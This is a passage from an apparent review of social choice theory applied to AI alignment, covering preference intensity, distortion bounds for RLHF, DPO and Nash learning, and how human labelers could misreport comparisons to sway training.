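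The difficulty arose because two different lotteries were acceptable for the same ranking. Carroll proves that rankings are enough if the operator's aims specify exactly one outcome or lottery for each set of rankings, or if they don't involve lotteries. In those cases, if the operator can achieve the aims with truthful reports however strong people's preferences are, a rule that asks only for rankings can do so too.

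Carroll's main theorem concerns people who know how they rank the outcomes but are unsure how strongly they feel, which may depend on what others know. B, for example, might care less about strict refusals after learning how often they had obstructed members of A. This plausibly describes both A and B, since few people have compared refusal policies before. The theorem assumes that there are at least two people, that none of them is ever indifferent between outcomes, and that the rule must keep them honest however their intensities depend on one another's information. Under these assumptions and a technical condition, the operator can achieve with rankings alone whatever any such rule could achieve. Even a very slight dependence is enough. But the theorem doesn't apply to an operator who wants to maximize total utility, and Carroll considers it clear that such an operator should ask about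 intensity.

Kim (2013), in *Ordinal versus Cardinal Voting Rules*, studies an operator with that aim but requires a weaker form of honesty. Truth-telling only has to be best for each person on average, given their beliefs about the others and assuming the others are truthful. Kim proves that some rule that meets this requirement uses intensity and achieves higher total expected utility than any rule based on rankings alone. He assumes at least three options and five voters, utilities drawn independently from the same distribution, and no option more likely than another to be popular.

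An example with two voters shows how this can work. Each voter ranks three options and says whether the second choice is worth more or less than about 0.71, on a scale where the favorite is worth 1 and the last choice 0. A favorite scores 1 point, a last choice scores 0, and a second choice scores about 0.85 if the voter says "more" and about 0.35 if the voter says "less". The option with the most points wins, and a lottery breaks ties.

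Saying "more" raises the second choice's chance of winning and lowers the favorite's. Kim sets the threshold so that a voter exactly at it is indifferent between the two answers, which makes it best for everyone else to answer truthfully. If second-choice utilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the voters' total expected utility is 1.625, compared with 1.583 under the best rule that uses only rankings.

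That is an improvement of less than 3%, and Kim notes that there would be none with only two options. His approach also can't capture everything that intensities could offer. Ehlers and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions about people's beliefs, always choosing the option with the highest total reported utility isn't truthful even on average. Kim's assumption that no option is known to be popular is also hard to defend for A and B, who know each other's views well.

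### False rankings

Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Satterthwaite (1974), in *Strategy-Proofness and Arrow's Conditions*, independently proved that voters can sometimes gain by submitting a false ranking under almost any rule based on rankings. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem concerns rules that select a single winner from people's rankings without using chance. If there are at least three options, voters may have any ranking, and every option wins under some set of rankings, then the only strategyproof rule is a dictatorship, under which the same voter's favorite always wins.

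Gibbard's version covers any procedure that doesn't use chance, whatever actions it asks people to take, so the operator can't solve the problem by redesigning the ballot. A majority vote between two options is also strategyproof and, like the median, falls outside the theorem's conditions.

Under the Borda count, which awards points for each position in a ranking, people can change the winner by submitting false rankings. Suppose five people are deciding how the assistant should respond to one type of borderline request. A response gets two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for each last place. All five rank a refusal last. Three prefer a plain answer to an answer with a warning, and the other two prefer the answer with a warning. If everyone ranks honestly, the plain answer wins by 8 points to 7. But if the two in the minority claim to prefer a refusal to a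 plain answer, the answer with a warning wins by 7 points to 6.

| | Everyone is honest | The two misreport |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain answer** | 8 | 6 |
| **Answer with a warning** | 7 | 7 |
| **Refusal** | 0 | 2 |

The two voters were honest about their favorite. They only moved the refusal, which nobody wanted, in between the two serious contenders, and this widened the gap between those contenders from one point to two on their ballots. The Borda count treats a difference in position as a difference in intensity, so people can still exaggerate. This matters for language models because RLHF can rank outputs much as a Borda count does.

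Either of the two could have forced a 7–7 tie by lying on their own. If the camps had been equal in size and both had lied this way, all three responses would have tied, even though everyone considered a refusal the worst.

Lotteries can make false rankings less attractive to some voters. Lederer (2025), in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, proposes a rule under which an option wins for certain if all but at most k voters rank it first. Otherwise, the rule picks a voter at random and selects that voter's favorite. Honesty is best for any voter whose utility gap between their first and second choices is at least k times the gap between their second and last. With three options and utilities from 0 to 1, this condition holds if the second choice is worth at most 1/2 when k is 1, or 1/3 when k is 2.

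Voters who like their top two options almost equally are harder to keep honest. Lederer proves that the rule can't be much more decisive than a random dictatorship if it must also work for these voters and must never select an option when everyone prefers some other one. Rankings don't show how strongly people prefer one option to another, so the operator would need some idea of that from elsewhere to know whether the rule would keep them honest.

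Lying about a ranking generally takes more knowledge than A's lie about curvature, which worked whatever B reported. The two voters in the Borda example had to know that the refusal was far behind, since otherwise their lie might have helped it win. In Kim's two-voter setting, a voter under the Borda count does best on average by ranking honestly when every ranking is equally likely.

This changes if the voters know that b and c are popular. A voter who ranks the options a, b, c, with b a very close second, then does better by putting b first. If the other voter ranks them c, b, a, an honest report produces a three-way tie that c might win, while the lie makes b win outright. Organized groups like A and B are more likely to know each other's preferences than labelers who work separately and never see one another's answers.

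## What is lost when intensity of preference is not reported

Suppose 100 people vote honestly between two refusal policies, P and Q. Of these, 51 slightly prefer P, valuing it at 0.51 and Q at 0.49, while the other 49 value P at 0 and Q at 1. Majority rule picks P by 51 votes to 49, but P's total utility is only about 26 (51 × 0.51), while Q's is about 74 (51 × 0.49 + 49). The ballots would be the same if the 51 cared a great deal and the 49 hardly at all, and then P would be the better choice.

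The distortion of a rule is the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility the rule delivers. A rule with a distortion of 4 always delivers at least a quarter of the best achievable average. Procaccia and Rosenschein introduced the measure in 2006, according to the survey *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021). Majority rule with two options has a distortion of 3 if each person's utilities sum to 1. At least half of the voters prefer the winner and value it at 1/2 or more, so the winner's average utility is at least 1/4 and the loser's is at most 3/4. The example with P and Q is therefore close to the worst case.

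Average utility, unlike the Nash product, depends on the scale each person uses. Someone whose numbers are all ten times larger counts ten times as much. Researchers usually prevent this by assuming that each person's utilities sum to 1 or range from 0 to 1. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) notes that without such a restriction, rankings contain little information about total utility. *Metric Distortion of Social Choice Rules* (2016) states that distortion in that case has no upper limit for rules without lotteries, and grows at least in proportion to m, the number of options, for rules with them. An operator who ignored the ballots and picked an option at random would already guarantee 1/m of the best total on average.

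### Rankings of many options

Now suppose everyone's utilities sum to 1, and 100 people rank 11 policies. They form ten groups of ten. Each group has a different favorite, and all 100 people have the same second choice. A rule without lotteries can go wrong in two ways:

- If it picks the shared second choice, that policy may be worth nothing to anyone, because people may value only their favorites.
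- If it picks one group's favorite, that group may value all 11 policies equally, at 1/11 each, while everyone else values their own favorite and the second choice at 1/2 each. The winner's total utility is then 0.9, and the second choice would have provided about 46.

The first mistake, which the Borda count makes, is worse because the loss has no limit. Plurality rule, which picks the policy with the most first places, avoids it. With m policies, at least 1/m of voters rank the winner first, and it is worth at least 1/m to each of them, so the distortion is at most m². No rule without lotteries can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, consider it a weakness of the classical theory that plurality comes out best, since plurality discards most of each ranking.

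Lotteries reduce the lowest possible distortion, which then grows in proportion to √m. *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (2026) credits earlier work with a rule that achieves this. It also warns that such bounds leave out constant factors, which can matter a great deal when there are few options.

The bounds are much lower if utility depends on distance. Suppose each person has an ideal value of x, the share of borderline requests the assistant answers, and wants the outcome as close to it as possible. If 51 people have an ideal just below 0.5 and 49 have an ideal of 1, a majority prefers x = 0 to x = 1, although the average distance is about 0.75 from x = 0 and 0.26 from x = 1. The ratio is close to 3, and 3 is the lowest worst-case ratio that any rule without lotteries can guarantee, however many options there are. But the distance assumption is restrictive. Gölz and colleagues point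 out that, under it, if one person likes both of two options and another person likes the first, the second person must like the other option too.

### Noisy comparisons

All of these bounds assume that people rank options without error, so a slight preference and a strong one produce the same ballot. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people answer less consistently when they care less. Suppose the 100 people compare P with Q under this model, with β = 5. Each of the 51 who slightly prefer P picks it with a probability of 52.5%, while each of the 49 who strongly prefer Q picks P with a probability of 0.7%. P wins only about 27% of the comparisons, so an operator who counts wins will choose Q, even though nobody stated an intensity or answered the same question twice.

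The operator benefits here from people's inconsistency. If β were above about 196, the 51 would pick P so reliably that P would again win most comparisons. Someone who wanted to exaggerate could imitate a high β by always choosing the same option.

Even with honest answers at β = 5, win rates measure intensity imperfectly, because the Bradley–Terry curve for the probability of picking an option flattens as the utility gap grows. A gap of 0.1 moves the probability about 12 percentage points from 50%, but a gap of 1 moves it only 49 points. If the curve were a straight line, the average win rate would measure the average gap exactly. Because it flattens, people with very strong preferences count for less than they should.

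Gölz and colleagues calculate how much utility can be lost this way. In their model, the number of users is unlimited, and each has a utility between 0 and 1 for every possible output. Each user answers one or more comparisons according to those utilities and a β that all users share. Developers normally limit how far training can move a model from a reference model, such as the pre-trained one, and distortion here compares a method with the best policy within the same limit. Gölz and colleagues analyze one prompt at a time and do not address how preferences carry over between prompts.

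Their main bound is

(β/2) · (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

which is about 2.5 at β = 5. The table gives their results for that value, along with one improvement by Alipour and Goyal. It includes direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model and is equivalent to RLHF in this analysis.

| Method | Distortion | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
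| Any method | At least 2.5 | Many options, and one comparison per user |
| Nash learning from human feedback | At most 2.5 | Any reference model, any limit, and nearly any way of choosing pairs |
| RLHF and DPO, no limit | More than 2.5, at most 6.4 | Developers draw the two outputs in a pair independently |
| RLHF and DPO, no limit | At most 5.1 (Alipour and Goyal) | As above, with all outputs equally likely |
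| RLHF and DPO, with a limit | Can grow exponentially with β | Labelers often compare outputs that the reference model rarely produces |
| RLHF and DPO, with a limit | Can be arbitrarily high | Developers draw the two outputs in a pair together, so that some pairs are much more common |

The lower bound for all methods comes from a population with two groups. About 2.5% of people value one special output at 1 and all others at 0. The rest value the special output at 0 and all others at 0.01. With β = 5, the groups balance exactly, so each output wins half of its comparisons with any other. The special output has an average utility of about 0.025 and the others about 0.010, but the data can't be used to tell which output is special, so a method can only pick at random and will usually be wrong when there are many outputs.

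If users answer two or more comparisons, a sophisticated method might find the special output from the pattern in each person's answers. Gölz and colleagues extend the bound to these cases only for methods, including RLHF, that rarely select an output that loses to every other one. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) concludes more generally that comparisons cannot identify the best response exactly, so developers can only approximate it.

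Nash learning from human feedback guarantees the best approximation available under these conditions. It uses Nash's concept of equilibrium and has nothing to do with his bargaining solution. Two copies of the model compete to produce the output that users would prefer, and training looks for a policy that wins at least half of the time against every policy within the limit. That includes the policy with the highest average utility. Gölz and colleagues show that, at β = 5, the rate at which one policy beats another can exceed one half by at most

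1.25 × (the first policy's average utility) − 0.49 × (the second's)

The learned policy wins at least half of its comparisons with the best policy, so this quantity cannot be negative when the learned policy comes first. The best policy's average utility is therefore at most 1.25/0.49, or about 2.5, times the learned policy's.

RLHF has no such guarantee, because it reduces all comparisons to one score per output. Without a limit, training pushes the model toward the Borda winner, the output that wins the largest share of its comparisons. With a limit, the scores can be misleading. Suppose 97% of users value output a at 0.2, b at 0 and c at 1, while the other 3% value b at 1 and a and c at 0. Labelers see c about 150 times as often as a or b, so they mostly compare a and b with c. In those comparisons, b wins 3.6% of the time and a wins 3.2%, because the 3% almost always pick b over c but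 are indifferent between a and c. The reward model then scores b above a, although a's average utility is 0.19 and b's is 0.03.

If training could make the model produce c, this error wouldn't matter, since c has both the highest score and the highest utility. But if the reference model almost never produces c and the new model must stay close to the reference model, the choice is effectively between a and b. RLHF then moves the model toward b, which has 6.5 times less utility than a. In a similar case with β = 10, the factor can exceed 500.

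The example requires labelers to compare outputs that the reference model seldom produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the comparisons come from the reference model's own outputs. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) cites a follow-up by Oko, Ulichney, Haghtalab and Bao, subtitled "RLHF is a decent utilitarian aligner". The bounds describe worst cases and don't estimate the loss in any deployed model. As an illustration, Gölz and colleagues suppose that a user picks the worst possible output over the best in 1% of comparisons. This implies a β of about 4.6 and a guaranteed distortion of 2.34 for Nash learning, which they consider quite reasonable.

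### Bargaining from rankings

Rankings are an even poorer basis for bargaining. As group A's lie about curvature showed, a ranking of sure outcomes does not determine the Nash solution. A ranking that also included lotteries would determine it, but A could lie about how it ranks lotteries as well.

Lloyd Shapley showed in 1969 that no rule based only on two parties' rankings can always leave both better off than having no deal, as *An Ordinal Bargaining Solution with Fixed-Point Property* (2014) states his result. An operator who has only those rankings therefore has no satisfactory bargaining solution to switch to.

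Suppose group A first reports the utility x and group B reports 1 − x, and they then change their reports to √x and 1 − √x. Neither ranking has changed, so a rule based on rankings must select the same x both times. But the two utilities add up to 1 and cover the same range in both cases, so a rule that depends only on the available utilities must give A the same utility, s, both times. That means x = s in the first case and x = s² in the second. These are equal only if s is 0 or 1, so one group gets everything it wants and the other gains nothing from the deal. The only alternative is a wasteful rule that leaves both groups with their no-agreement utility. A rule that meets both requirements therefore cannot be both efficient and symmetric.

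The operator can avoid the impossibility by considering what the outcomes are. Fixing x at 1/2 requires no utilities and leaves both groups better off. But the result then depends on the units. 1/2 would be a different policy if x measured the share of sensitive topics the assistant would discuss instead of the share of requests it would answer. Shapley later showed that ordinal solutions exist for three parties, so the impossibility is specific to two.

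### Asking how much better

Developers can recover intensity most directly by asking for it. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that developers need this information even when there is only one person to satisfy. Suppose one model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while another improves the style of two answers. Plain comparisons favor the second model two to one. Two people could agree about which answer is better on every prompt and still prefer different models because they weigh the prompts differently. Their comparison data would be identical, so no training method that relies only on that data could satisfy both.

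Whitfill and Slocum also doubt that consistency reveals importance. Almost everyone will pick an answer without a spelling mistake over the same answer with one, and sound medical advice over dangerous advice. The Bradley–Terry model would infer roughly equal utility gaps from these choices. This is a serious objection to using noise to infer intensity, since we can recover intensity in the example with P and Q only if we assume that people waver only when they care little.

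Whitfill and Slocum had five labelers state, for more than 25,000 pairs of responses, how much they would pay to replace one response with the other, and then changed DPO to fit these amounts. The labelers said that stating an amount took 6–10% longer than picking the better response.

In the most direct test, labelers chose between two models that differed on only three prompts. The modified method favored the model they preferred in 90% of 401 cases, and standard DPO did so in 83%. Results were more mixed when a real chatbot was trained on the data. On new pairs, the two methods favored the better response about equally often, at 51.6% and 51.1%. When each pair was weighted by the amount the labelers had stated, the modified method scored 56.7% and standard DPO 52.8%. On style, the modified method scored lower, at 55.6% compared with 66.7%, which fits the idea that it gives up minor improvements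 for important ones.

The labelers never paid anything, so a strategic labeler could name any amount. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeler's figures by their standard deviation, which cancels the effect of multiplying every figure by ten. But a labeler can still give one comparison extra weight by claiming to be almost indifferent about the others. Quadratic voting addresses this by charging people for the strength of preference they claim.

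### Timing the answer

People tend to decide faster when one option is much better, so response times also carry information about intensity. In the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of choice in psychology, a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until it reaches a threshold in favor of one. The evidence drifts toward the better option at a speed equal to the utility gap. The model's choice probabilities are the same as in the Bradley–Terry model. With β = 5, the 49 people who care strongly about Q would take about 2.5 units of time on average, and the 51 who are nearly indifferent would take about 6.2.

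*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) describes response times as essentially free to collect, and finds that they let developers learn preferences from fewer comparisons. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses them when several annotators share preferences. The method in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) works without repeated answers or shared preferences. It gives each answer a weight that is larger in magnitude for faster answers, and positive if the person picks the first option and negative otherwise. For any individual, the expected weight is exactly the utility gap between the two options, so averaging over many people gives the average gap, even if each person answers once and remains anonymous.

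With enough data, the operator can choose the option with the highest average utility, which brings the distortion down to 1. The lower bound of 2.5 still holds for methods that use only the choices. Reaching 1 requires everyone to have the same threshold, meaning they are equally cautious. Otherwise, an impulsive person's quick decision would look like a strong preference.

Echenique and colleagues tested the method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. They compared its estimate of the average preference with one based on each person's full set of choices. On a similarity measure where 1 is a perfect match, their method scored about 0.998, and a single Bradley–Terry model scored 0.993–0.994. The improvement is real but small because the simpler method already did well. Choices between language model outputs may be harder to time, since people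 also have to read the outputs, and standard datasets for training language models don't record response times.

The method also assumes that nobody is trying to influence the result through speed. A very fast answer gets a weight roughly proportional to one divided by the time taken. If someone in the example answered in a tenth of the time that the 49 take on average, that answer would count almost ten times as much as the largest utility gap anyone can have. An operator could discard implausibly fast answers, but would have to decide how fast an honest person could plausibly answer.

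### Intensity under a truthful rule

An operator who collected full numerical utilities could avoid distortion entirely if everyone were honest. Bhaskar and Ghosh (2018), in *On the Welfare of Cardinal Voting Mechanisms*, study how much of this advantage remains when the rule must also be truthful, their term for strategyproof. They assume each person's utilities sum to 1.

Very little of the benefit of asking for intensities survives when the rule must be truthful. Without lotteries, the best truthful rule has a distortion proportional to m × n, where m is the number of options and n is the number of voters. Under a dictatorship, for example, the dictator may value her favorite at only 1/m, while everyone else values it at 0 and another option at 1. With lotteries, the distortion of a truthful rule must grow at least in proportion to √m. Truthful rules that use only rankings already come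 close, at √(m log m), so asking for numbers can improve on them only slightly. If the rule must also select any option that is everyone's favorite, the distortion grows at least in proportion to m.

Random dictatorship, which meets that last requirement, can be very wasteful. In Dutta and colleagues' example, 1,000 people have different favorites but the same second choice. If everyone likes the second choice almost as much as their favorite and values everything else at 0, random dictatorship delivers only about a thousandth of the utility that the second choice would have provided. Alipour and Goyal show that the rule's distortion still grows in proportion to the number of options when people rank with Bradley–Terry errors, while the Borda count's distortion doesn't depend on that number.

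The same trade-off appears in recent alignment research. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes a strategyproof method in which people vote separately on each decision the AI system will make. The method keeps the direction of each person's preference but discards its strength, so that nobody gains by exaggerating. If the 100 people used it with a simple majority to choose between P and Q, they would get P.

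Better results are possible if honesty only has to be approximately optimal. Bhaskar and Ghosh construct a rule that is truthful in this weaker sense and has a distortion close to 1. They also analyze a rule that isn't truthful at all, in which the operator simply picks the option with the highest reported total. Some of its equilibria are arbitrarily bad, but the ones that voters reach through what Bhaskar and Ghosh call natural dynamics give outcomes close to the best possible.

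## Strategic answers to the pairwise comparisons that train language models

A labeler can exaggerate her preferences even if she only picks the better of two outputs and never states a number. RLHF relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which treats consistent answers as a sign of a large utility gap, so she can make a slight preference look strong by answering more consistently than her true preferences warrant.

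Of the 100 people who compare policies P and Q with β = 5, 51 slightly prefer P but choose it only a little more than half the time, so P wins about 27% of the comparisons. If those 51 pick P every time, its win rate rises to 51%. An operator who counts wins then chooses P instead of Q, and total utility falls from about 74 to 26.

Each of the 51 prefers P, so every answer is true on its own, and only the pattern is misleading. If the operator asked them the same question many times, their answers would look just like those of people who care a great deal.

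People with the weakest preferences have the most room to exaggerate. The 49 who strongly prefer Q can do little to counter exaggeration by the others, because they already pick Q 99.3% of the time. Always picking Q would lower P's win rate by only a third of a percentage point.

### When exaggerating pays

If the operator always deploys the winner, this exaggeration works only if many labelers join in, since P wins most comparisons only if at least 49 of the 51 do. But language models usually choose their outputs partly at random, and then even a single labeler can gain by exaggerating. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that RLHF gives everyone the same expected utility as a lottery that draws a labeler for each decision and copies the choice she would make. A labeler who never wavers in her answers therefore gains, because the lottery picks her preferred option every time she is drawn instead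 of only some of the time.

They prove that a respondent therefore always benefits from answering more consistently than she feels, and that she always benefits more the more she exaggerates. The gain can be tiny. If one of the 51 stops wavering in her answers, the model picks P about half a percentage point more often. She gains about 0.0001, and each of the 49 loses about 0.005.

The proof assumes that utility is a weighted sum of fixed features of the outputs, that each labeler supplies a fixed share of the answers, and that the model faces the same mix of decisions in use as in training. Under these assumptions, RLHF becomes strategyproof once everybody answers with complete consistency, because the answers then show only which option each person prefers, as votes do. If everybody in the example exaggerated to that point, the model would pick P 51% of the time instead of 27%, and expected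 total utility would fall from about 61 to 50.

Filtering out inconsistent labelers could make strategic reporting a bigger problem, because it might remove people who honestly waver and keep those who consistently exaggerate. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) attribute inconsistent answers to nonstrategic causes. People may have no real opinion, form one on the spot, or understand the same question differently. In two RLHF datasets, filtering out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

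### False answers and the Borda count

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) credits Siththaranjan and colleagues, among others, with showing that RLHF implicitly uses a voting rule, the Borda count, even when its designers don't intend to. The Borda count ranks options by their number of pairwise wins. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model scores each output so that its predicted number of wins matches its actual number. If labelers compare every pair equally often, an output with more wins must get a higher score, so the reward model ranks the outputs as the Borda count would.

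Labelers in RLHF can gain from false answers, much as voters can gain from false rankings under the Borda count. A labeler who wants an answer with a warning to beat a plain answer can falsely pick a refusal over the plain answer whenever she sees that pair. She has less control than a voter because the developer chooses the pairs and may never show her the one she needs.

This lie works even if everyone answers consistently. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that fully consistent answers make RLHF strategyproof, but they assume that the finished model only ever decides between two options at a time and that people care about each decision separately. If the model instead chooses among many outputs for the same prompt, a false answer about one pair can change which of the other outputs it produces.

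### How much one labeler can change

Kleine Buening and colleagues study labelers who want to steer the finished model. Each of k labelers compares n pairs of outputs selected by the developer. As in the previous model, a labeler's utility is a weighted sum of known features, such as how detailed an output is or how strong its warnings are. An honest labeler answers with the Bradley–Terry probabilities that her true weights imply. A strategic labeler invents other weights and answers as if they were hers. She can exaggerate by scaling up all her weights, or misstate what she wants by changing some of them.

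Labelers can gain by lying under Pessimistic Social Welfare, an existing method that estimates the weight each labeler puts on each feature of an answer and maximizes total utility. Suppose one labeler cares only about detail and another only about warnings, each with a weight of 1. The developer can train the model to give a balanced answer, which scores 1/2 on both features, or a blunt one, which scores 3/4 on detail and 0 on warnings. With honest reports, the balanced answer wins by a total of 1 to 0.75. If the first labeler pretends to dislike warnings as much as she likes detail, the blunt answer wins by 0.75 to 0.5. Her true utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the other labeler's falls from 0.5 to 0. The same kind of lie also works against MaxMin-RLHF, which is designed to make the worst-off labeler as well off as possible.

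One labeler can do far more damage by overstating a feature that nobody cares about. Suppose 100 labelers each put a weight of 0.01 on accuracy, and one more puts a weight of 1 on brevity. The developer must choose between two outputs:

- The accurate output scores almost 1 on accuracy and 0 on everything else.
- The bulleted output scores 0.01 on brevity and almost 1 on bullet points, which no labeler values.

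The accurate output has a total utility of about 1, and the bulleted one has 0.01. If the labeler who likes brevity answers as if she cared only about bullet points, with a weight of 1, the bulleted output wins narrowly. She gains 0.01, while the other 100 labelers lose all their utility. Kleine Buening and colleagues use this construction to show that a single strategic labeler can destroy almost all achievable utility.

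The liar in this example claims a preference 100 times as strong as anyone else's. A developer could prevent this by rescaling every labeler's weights to the same overall size, but that would not stop the lie about warnings. After rescaling, the first labeler's reported weights would be about 0.71 and −0.71, and the blunt answer would still win, by 0.53 to 0.50.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method (one that gives labelers no reason to lie) obtains at most 1/k of the achievable utility, where k is the number of labelers. With 100 labelers, that is at most 1%, however many comparisons each of them answers.

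The proof turns an election into a training problem. Each candidate becomes an output, and each voter becomes a labeler who values her favorite at 1, her second choice at almost 1, and the rest at almost 0. A strategyproof training method would then also be a strategyproof voting rule, and the theorems of Gibbard and Satterthwaite leave few of those:

- Without lotteries, the rule must either obey a dictator or choose between two fixed outputs. The dictator's favorite may be everyone else's last choice, in which case it delivers a total utility of about 1 when another output would have delivered about k. Two fixed outputs may both be nearly worthless.
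- With lotteries, the rule must be a random mixture of those two types. As in Dutta and colleagues' example, the labelers may share only a second choice, which no dictator picks and which the fixed pairs rarely include if there are enough outputs. The total is again about 1 instead of k.

These cases require a method that works for any preferences and any set of outputs. A developer who can rule out some of those preferences or outputs can get better results.

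### Taking the median of the labelers' weights

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method called Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is here the set of weights that makes a labeler's answers most probable. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate each labeler's weights from her own answers.
2. Around each estimate, mark out the range of weights that her answers could plausibly reflect. The range shrinks as she answers more comparisons.
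3. Take the median weight for each feature across labelers. Because the true weights are uncertain, do this for every combination of plausible weights, which gives a set of possible medians.
4. Rate each possible policy by the lowest utility it would have under any of those medians, and choose the policy with the highest rating.

Suppose the developer knew everyone's reported weights exactly and could adjust each feature independently. The best policy would push a feature as high as possible if its median weight was positive, and as low as possible if it was negative. The method would therefore amount to a majority vote on the direction of each feature. As with median ratings, a labeler on the losing side couldn't reverse the result by claiming a stronger preference.

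With a limited number of answers, truth-telling is only approximately optimal. Suppose someone picks P over Q 52.5% of the time. If she answers 25 comparisons honestly, there is about a 40% chance that she will pick Q more often than P, and the developer may count her on the wrong side. She can avoid this by always picking P, so she still has some reason to exaggerate. With 2,500 honest answers, the chance that she will pick Q more often falls below 1%.

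The main guarantee is that, with high probability, a labeler's gain from misreporting stays below a limit proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons she answers. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the limit. The limit also depends on how well her comparisons cover the policies the model might adopt, including bad ones that a lie could bring about.

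A further guarantee limits how far the chosen policy can fall short of the best one. With k labelers who each make n comparisons, the limit has one part proportional to √(d/k), which shrinks as labelers are added, and another proportional to k√(d/n), which grows. If the developer doubles the number of labelers, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second part constant, which is difficult when labelers contribute only a few each.

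The method also assumes that the developer can set the average level of every feature independently of the others. This is restrictive because features of text often conflict. A very short answer can't be thorough, and a refusal can't contain much detail.

Suppose the balanced and the blunt answer are the only ones available. Three labelers give detail and warnings these weights:

| | Detail | Warnings |
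|---|---|---|
| **First labeler** | 1 | 0.4 |
| **Second labeler** | 0.5 | 1 |
| **Third labeler** | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Median** | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The balanced answer scores higher under the median weights, but the first labeler prefers the blunt one, which she values at 0.75, compared with 0.70 for the balanced one. If she claims not to care about warnings, the median weight on warnings falls to 0 and the blunt answer wins. Because the developer is choosing between two packages of features, the labeler can get a level of detail she prefers by misreporting her view of warnings.

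Even when everyone is honest, the method can choose an option with lower average utility, because medians ignore how strongly people prefer one option to another. Among the 100 people, the median utility gap favors P by 0.02, so the method would choose P, although the average gap favors Q by about 0.48. The proof of the second guarantee treats the median as close to the average when there are many labelers. This is reasonable if people's weights are spread symmetrically, but in this example, adding more people in the same proportions would never bring the median closer to the average.

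*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) also guarantees only a limited form of honesty. Its method gives groups influence in proportion to their size, and the paper assumes that each group cares only about how often the model produces its favorite output. Each group then does best to name its true favorite. It may still gain by misreporting the rest of its preferences, but the paper proves an upper limit on that gain.

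### Letting a random labeler decide

Wojtowicz and colleagues' main example of a strategyproof method is random dictatorship, with a new labeler drawn at random for each decision. The developer doesn't need a separate model for each labeler, because a single model that varies its answers at random can give every labeler the same expected utility as the random draw, or as close to it as desired.

Hylland's theorem assumes that people may have any utilities. It doesn't apply when utilities are weighted sums of features, so other methods, such as a majority vote on each decision, are possible too.

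The guarantee holds only if the chosen features capture what people care about, and Wojtowicz and colleagues leave measuring how well the features do this to future work. The developer must also set each labeler's chance of being drawn before seeing any reports. Otherwise, labelers could misreport to improve their chances.

Random dictatorship has no limit on its worst-case loss, because a few people with very strong preferences may face a majority with weak ones. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not find this pattern in four datasets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model outputs, and the method lost only a limited fraction of the achievable utility. But they estimated people's preferences from the recorded choices, which they treated as honest, so the comparison shows how much utility is lost by preventing lies but doesn't measure how often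 people lie.

Exaggeration can also become pointless when developers repeatedly train models on selected outputs of earlier models. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) models a developer and a public that take turns selecting outputs, both with Bradley–Terry probabilities. After enough rounds, only the developer's favorite outputs survive, and among those only the ones the public likes best. Stronger preferences don't change which outputs survive. The public can't improve the final result by exaggerating, but that is because the developer has nearly dictatorial control over it.

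### Rewarding accuracy over time

A developer who works with the same labelers for a long time could give more weight to those who prove reliable. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, design such a method for questions with a correct answer, such as which of two traffic reports is right. Each worker states the probability that the first report is correct, and the platform uses a weighted average of these numbers to train its model. Once road sensor data show the truth, the platform multiplies each worker's weight by

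1 − α × (reported probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the first report was correct and 0 if it was not, and α sets how quickly weights change. If a worker handles several questions in a round, the platform averages the squared errors.

Scoring workers by squared error gives them a reason to report their true beliefs. Someone who believes the probability is 0.6 expects an error of 0.24 if she reports 0.6, and 0.40 if she reports 1. More generally, a report that differs from her belief raises her expected error by the square of the difference.

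Rules that seem just as sensible can reward misreporting. Hao and Duan describe one that gives a worker a weight of 1 if her report is within 0.2 of the outcome, 0.5 if it is within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A worker who believes the outcome will be 1 with probability 0.6, and 0 otherwise, expects a weight of 0.3 if she reports 0.6 honestly and 0.6 if she reports 0.8 or more.

Hao and Duan prove that two common ways of weighting workers can reward misreporting. One estimates the correct answer from the workers' own reports, so workers can appear reliable by agreeing with the majority. The other, called Hedge, reduces a worker's weight exponentially as their squared errors accumulate, and some workers can gain by overstating their confidence. Taking the median of the reports keeps workers honest in this setting but never gives more weight to the most accurate worker. Under Hao and Duan's method,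 the average loss per round approaches that of the best single worker as the number of rounds grows.

The method needs a correct answer that the platform can check later, which Hao and Duan acknowledge is unavailable in ordinary crowdsourcing. No sensor could show whether group A or group B is right about x, the share of borderline requests to answer. The method also assumes that workers want as much weight or pay as possible and don't care how the model behaves. A member of group A who cared could gain weight by giving accurate answers, then use it to push for a higher x.

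### Evidence about real labelers

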